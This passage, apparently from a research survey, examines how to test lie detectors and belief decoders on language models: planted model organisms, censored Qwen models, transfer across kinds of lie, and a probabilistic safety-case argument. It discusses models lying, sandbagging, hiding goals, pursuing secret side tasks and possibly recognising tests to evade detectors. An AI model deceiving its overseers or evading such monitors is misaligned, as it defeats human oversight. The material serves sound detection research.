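### One property, several training methods

Organisms that behave alike can differ greatly in how easily tools expose them. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, gave models of about one billion parameters one of three harmless properties: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of bringing up submarines in military discussions. They used four kinds of training:

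- imitation of sample conversations
- synthetic documents
- direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour one response over another
- a rerun of one stage of the original model's own assistant training, after the team had altered some of the data to fit the property

The team ran each of the first three methods with and without an equal amount of unrelated data, which made seven methods in all. The rerun comes closest to how a habit might arise in ordinary training. They adjusted the training so that all versions of a property showed it about equally often, usually within six percentage points of the rerun version. This kept a tool from doing better on one version just because the behaviour was stronger.

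Activation oracles and three other activation-based tools still did much better on some versions than on others. The rerun version was usually among the hardest for the oracles to read, but otherwise the ranking of the methods changed with the property, the tool and the base model. Chance variation in training probably doesn't explain the spread, because shuffling the training data made little difference in a check on the cake models. However, most tools read those models poorly anyway.

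The team trained 96 more models, most of them to imitate the organisms' answers. Each of these students started from a different base model than its teacher. The students showed the properties about as often as their teachers did, but the oracles identified those properties much less often in the students.

| Models | Average accuracy of activation oracles |
|---|---|
| Organisms trained directly | 41.1% |
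| All students of those organisms | 16.3% |
| Students of organisms trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Students of organisms trained on synthetic documents | 21.7% |
| Students of organisms trained with DPO | 5.6% |

Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the original organisms are easier to read partly because their training text was unnatural in style, and that the students never saw that text. A student may also have learned to state the cake facts without believing them, since the team matched how often the models stated the facts, not how firmly they believed them. An oracle that found no belief in such a student would be right. Experimenters who use students to test a belief decoder therefore need to confirm that each student holds the belief.

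Adding unrelated data did not reliably make an organism harder to read. In eight comparisons, the oracles' accuracy fell substantially in two, rose substantially in two and barely changed in four. Earlier work found that even a little unrelated text weakened the traces of finetuning, so the effect of adding it may depend on the organism.

The tools generally did better when they could compare an organism with its original model, which often isn't possible for a deployed model. The comparison also affected which organisms looked easy. For the Italian food preference, oracles that read only the organism's activations did about equally well on every version, while oracles that read the difference between the two models did far better on some versions than on others.

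These were very small models with harmless properties, so the figures may not hold for large ones. The figures are still a good reason not to rely on one way of making organisms. Experimenters could implant the belief about the valves in three ways, with documents, with conversations and by imitation, and report the decoder's results for each.

### Whether an organism still works like an ordinary model

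Finetuning can also damage an organism in ways that change how well a tool works on it. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) proposes three criteria for a good organism, measured against the original model: it shows the planted behaviour, it keeps its general abilities, and its outputs and activations look natural.

| What they check | How they measure it | Ideal result |
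|---|---|---|
| Planted behaviour | How often it appears with its trigger, and with only the trigger removed | Often with the trigger, rarely without it |
| General abilities | Exam questions, ratings of ordinary conversation, and tests in the organism's subject | Same as the original |
| Natural reasoning | A judge model tries to tell the organism's reasoning on maths problems from the original's | 50% correct, which is guessing |
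| Natural activations | They translate the trace left by finetuning into words, as described earlier, and count those related to the planted behaviour | No related words |

In a survey of 11 earlier studies that built model organisms, all reported how often the planted behaviour appeared. Only four fully reported general knowledge, only one fully reported the naturalness of reasoning, and only one fully reported the naturalness of activations. None fully reported the quality of ordinary conversation.

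This can hide serious damage. Wang, Bau and Wallace examined 80 organisms from Pando, a published set of models that each follow a hidden rule, such as one for deciding when to buy a car. On a scale where the original model scores 100%, these organisms scored 85.7% for conversation and 46.7% for natural reasoning. One had learned to reply only "yes" or "no" and gave no explanation when asked for one, which an auditor could mistake for concealment.

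To compare training methods, the team gave Llama 3.1 8B three medical biases: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, treating young patients aggressively, and giving Asian patients low doses. They considered only model organisms that showed the bias often enough. The scores below run from 0 to 1, where 1 means the model organism is indistinguishable from the original model.

| Training choice | Result |
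|---|---|
| DPO instead of imitation of the biased answers | Medical accuracy 0.10 to 0.17 higher |
| Adding ordinary chat data | Natural reasoning 0.03 to 0.16 lower, in all six comparisons |
| Moving a DPO model's weights part of the way back to the original's | Highest combined score for all three biases |

The chat data changed the style of the models' reasoning. For example, 11.1% of the reasoning samples used bulleted lists, compared with 1.5% for the original model. The third method, called merging, takes a weighted average:

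merged weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × trained weights

For one organism with the age bias, reducing q from 1 to 0.8 left the biased answers about as common, but at 0.6 or below they became too rare for the organism to qualify. Experimenters could try merging on the Tarvold models, but they would have to check that both the belief and the behaviour survived.

More natural organisms can be either easier or harder to audit. When the team reanalysed 19 organisms from *The Model Organism Lottery*, a tool that translates activations directly into words worked better on organisms that had kept more general knowledge (correlation 0.76). Among the medical organisms, a similar tool revealed more about the race bias in models with higher medical accuracy (0.49), but less about the gender bias in models that were better at conversation (−0.40). These are only correlations, but they suggest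 that damage can make a test either too easy or too hard, so experimenters can't assume which way to correct for it.

The measures also score a model as more realistic the closer it is to its original. That helps reveal the side effects of finetuning, but a model can look almost identical to its original on unrelated text and still store a planted belief in an unusual way. Wang, Bau and Wallace warn that developers could train organisms to score well on these measures without making them more realistic.

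### Censored models as a natural test

Some models already give false answers that they seem to have the knowledge to correct. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studies open-weight models from Chinese developers. Qwen3 models often make false claims about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs, but sometimes answer correctly.

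The team generated 960 questions on 12 censored topics and kept the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately. They tuned their methods on 10 of these and tested them on the other 90. They collected more than 1,500 relevant facts from answers by GPT-4.1-mini, an uncensored model. They kept a fact only if it appeared in at least three of 20 answers and a different model confirmed it.

The best evidence that the models know these facts comes from training that never mentioned them. At first, the smaller of two Qwen3 models revealed 26% of the facts over ten answers to each question. After finetuning on examples of honesty about unrelated subjects, it revealed 73%. The extra facts must have come from what the model had already learned, but this doesn't prove that the model had them in mind, or believed them, when it gave a false answer.

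When the team presented each answer as another model's work, the censored models judged their own answers about as accurately as GPT-4.1-mini did. Asking a model directly whether its last response was inaccurate was less reliable, and the smaller model answered yes more often after truthful answers than after false ones. A probe trained on unrelated true statements, each paired with an instruction to be accurate or inaccurate, nearly matched the self-judgements on the smaller model but did worse on the larger one.

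Hollinsworth and colleagues put the same 90 questions to five versions of Qwen3.5 and to Kimi K3. Their four probe designs ranked the answers very well on every model except the smallest, where the AUROCs were 0.61 to 0.80. On the four larger Qwen models, two of the designs, using thresholds set on the training material, flagged 86% to 100% of the false answers and at most 4% of the truthful ones. On Kimi K3, two designs flagged every false answer and no truthful one, but the other two flagged only 43% and 17% of the false answers.

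These scores are much better than the probes' results on most planted organisms, but the test was easier in some ways. A judge model rated each answer from 0 to 100 for falsehood, and the team used only answers rated above 90 or below 10. This excluded 81% to 92% of each model's answers. The truthful answers also came from only 2 to 22 of the 90 questions, so a probe could have learned something about the questions rather than about the model's honesty.

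The labels also mark whether a statement is false, not whether the model believes it, so a probe could succeed by recognizing the tone of official statements. Experimenters could test this by adding two kinds of answers that a lie detector shouldn't flag: accurate answers in the same tone, and false answers that the model gives because it doesn't know the correct ones.

Censorship is also only partly natural, since the developers trained the models to do it. It may resemble a planted behaviour more than deception that nobody intended. The result of a belief-relative check also depends on who the principal is, so a false answer alone doesn't decide it. The answer has a positive gap if the principal is a user who wants the facts, but may have none if the principal is a developer who wants the topic censored.

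Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested ordinary models with the misleading hints described earlier. On seven of nine models, their most flexible probe flagged 53% to 97% of the answers that contradicted the model's belief and at most 7% of the honest ones. On the two smallest models, it flagged at least 20% of honest answers. These labels match the model's beliefs more closely than the political labels do. But before reading the activations, the team asked the model whether it would have given the same answer without the answer key, and an auditor who didn't know about the hint couldn't have asked that question.

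### From one kind of lie to another

A detector that works on a new model may still fail on a new kind of lie. For example, the finetuned detectors that Hopkins and colleagues built with Anthropic had an AUROC of 0.95 on familiar kinds of lie but at most 0.75 on others. Most of the improvement from finetuning came within the first 400 training examples, and further training didn't close the gap. Detectors trained on other lies could barely detect deliberate underperformance.

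They suggest three explanations, each of which also casts doubt on whether the examples were lies:

- The model may not know why it gave its answer. In one setting, a star marked the wrong option in a multiple-choice question. The model chose that option and then gave a plausible reason that didn't mention the star. If the part of the process that wrote the explanation had no information about the star's effect, the model wasn't hiding anything.
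- The answer may have been a reflex, as when an unsure model agrees with a user because of how the question is worded.
- The context may have changed the belief, for example when a model plays a company's press officer.

In all three cases, a detector could do well on a familiar setting by learning what that setting looks like.

The judge model's review changed about a quarter of the labels overall, and 46% in one setting that tested whether models favour their own earlier statements. If a quarter of the labels were wrong at random, in a test with equal numbers of lies and honest answers, even a perfect detector would have an AUROC of only 0.75. The result on unfamiliar lies was close to that, but the original label errors don't explain it by themselves, because the main experiments used the revised labels. Nobody knows how many errors remained. The judge agreed with a human reviewer in 60%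 to 100% of cases, depending on the category, but the reviewer checked at most ten examples in each.

Hollinsworth and colleagues had more success with transfer. They applied probes trained on FIBS, their collection of falsehoods, to AI agents that had a secret side task as well as the user's task. The best AUROC in one set of simulated workplaces was 98.7%. But the agents' instructions described the side task, so the activations may have carried information from that text. An agent that had developed its own goal would have no such text in its prompt.

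In this study, the number of training examples mattered more than their variety. The probes kept improving as the team added examples, up to about 153,000. When the team held the number fixed and added more families of falsehood, only 16 of 108 comparisons showed a clear gain, nearly all with small training sets. Hopkins and colleagues also found that variety didn't help. The two studies used different models, labels and detectors, so we can't tell from them why transfer worked in one and not the other. Until that is clear, experimenters should leave whole kinds of lie out of a detector's training and report its results on them separately.

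### Two standards of evidence

How much these failures matter depends on which of Cooney and colleagues' two hopes the detector is meant to fulfil. The weak hope is that it will be one useful tool in a wider audit. It can be useful there even if it responds to general misbehaviour instead of lying, because investigators will look for other evidence. Experimenters can test this use by planting harmful conduct and seeing whether the detector helps to find it, without having to prove what the model believes. An audit needs other tools anyway, since a model could have a harmful goal without being aware of it and honestly deny having it.

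Cooney and colleagues focus on the strong hope, which requires claims such as that there is less than a 5% chance that a model believes it has a certain harmful goal. They do so because the most dangerous models may need to know their own goals to pursue a plan across many conversations. A single harmful action might be a mistake that is unlikely to recur, but evidence that the model also had a harmful goal would be a stronger reason to expect more harm.

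Nobody can verify a claim like this directly, so they sketch a structured argument that connects it to experiments. In outline, it needs these steps:

1. One team builds models that lie, and proves that they hold the contrary beliefs.
2. Another team tries to identify the lies, under rules that make its task at least as hard as it would be with a deployed model. This gives an estimate of how many lies the detector misses at an acceptable rate of false alarms.
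3. The teams show that the models didn't make their lies easier to detect because they recognized the test.
4. They show that the test put the detector under at least as much pressure as the training of a leading model would.
5. They combine the miss rate with the remaining doubts to give a probability for the model in question.

Cooney and colleagues don't think anyone can yet make this argument with high confidence. Proving that a model holds the beliefs is hard, as described earlier, and an outside team has far less computing power and data than a leading developer. Researchers have also rarely tested detectors against models trained to defeat them.

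A calculation shows how much an auditor's estimate can depend on whether a detector's accuracy carries over to another model. Before testing a model that denies having a certain goal, the auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that it believes it has the goal. On model organisms, the detector catches 94% of false denials and wrongly flags 2% of true ones. It doesn't flag this model's denial. The table shows the auditor's new estimate, allowing for the chance that the detector would always miss this kind of belief.

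| Chance that the detector can't read the belief | Probability that the model believes it has the goal |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 3.8% |
| 30% | 8.0% |

In the second row, the overall miss rate is 0.9 × 6% + 0.1 × 100% = 15.4%. The new probability is (0.2 × 0.154)/(0.2 × 0.154 + 0.8 × 0.98), or 3.8%. To keep this probability below 5%, the chance that the detector doesn't transfer can be no more than about 15%. The evidence from varied organisms and unfamiliar lies doesn't justify that much confidence. Testing more organisms of the same type would make the 94% estimate more precise but would do little to reduce the doubt about transfer.

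### What a report of the test should disclose

Readers can judge how far a result carries only if they know how the experimenters obtained it. A report on a belief-relative check should state:

- how the experimenters made each organism, including the base model, the training method, any unrelated data and the number of separate propositions they implanted
- how strongly each organism held the belief and showed the conduct compared with its controls, and how much general ability it lost
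- what the decoder could use, such as the original model, the written reasoning, or a question that named the belief or the source of pressure
- who or what labelled the cases, how many labels changed on review, and how many cases the experimenters left out
- where the threshold came from, and how often the decoder raised a false alarm on new honest cases of the same kind
- any layer, prompt or question that the experimenters chose after seeing the test results
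- separate results for each organism and each kind of lie, and for any models not built for the test
- whether the result is meant as a lead for investigators or as a probability and, if it is a probability, what starting estimate and allowance for failed transfer it includes

Separate results matter because an average can hide a method that fails. The table gives an invented example for 60 Tarvold models with confirmed beliefs. A reading counts as correct if it falls on the same side of the decision threshold as the belief.

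| How the experimenters implanted the belief | Correct readings |
|---|---|
| Synthetic documents | 19 of 20 |
| Conversations | 18 of 20 |
| Imitation of another organism | 11 of 20 |
| **All models** | **48 of 60** |

The decoder was right 80% of the time overall, but only 55% of the time on models trained by imitation. Someone who wants to use it on a new model should plan for accuracy of 55% or lower, because nobody knows which of these training methods, if any, resembles the way the new model's beliefs formed.
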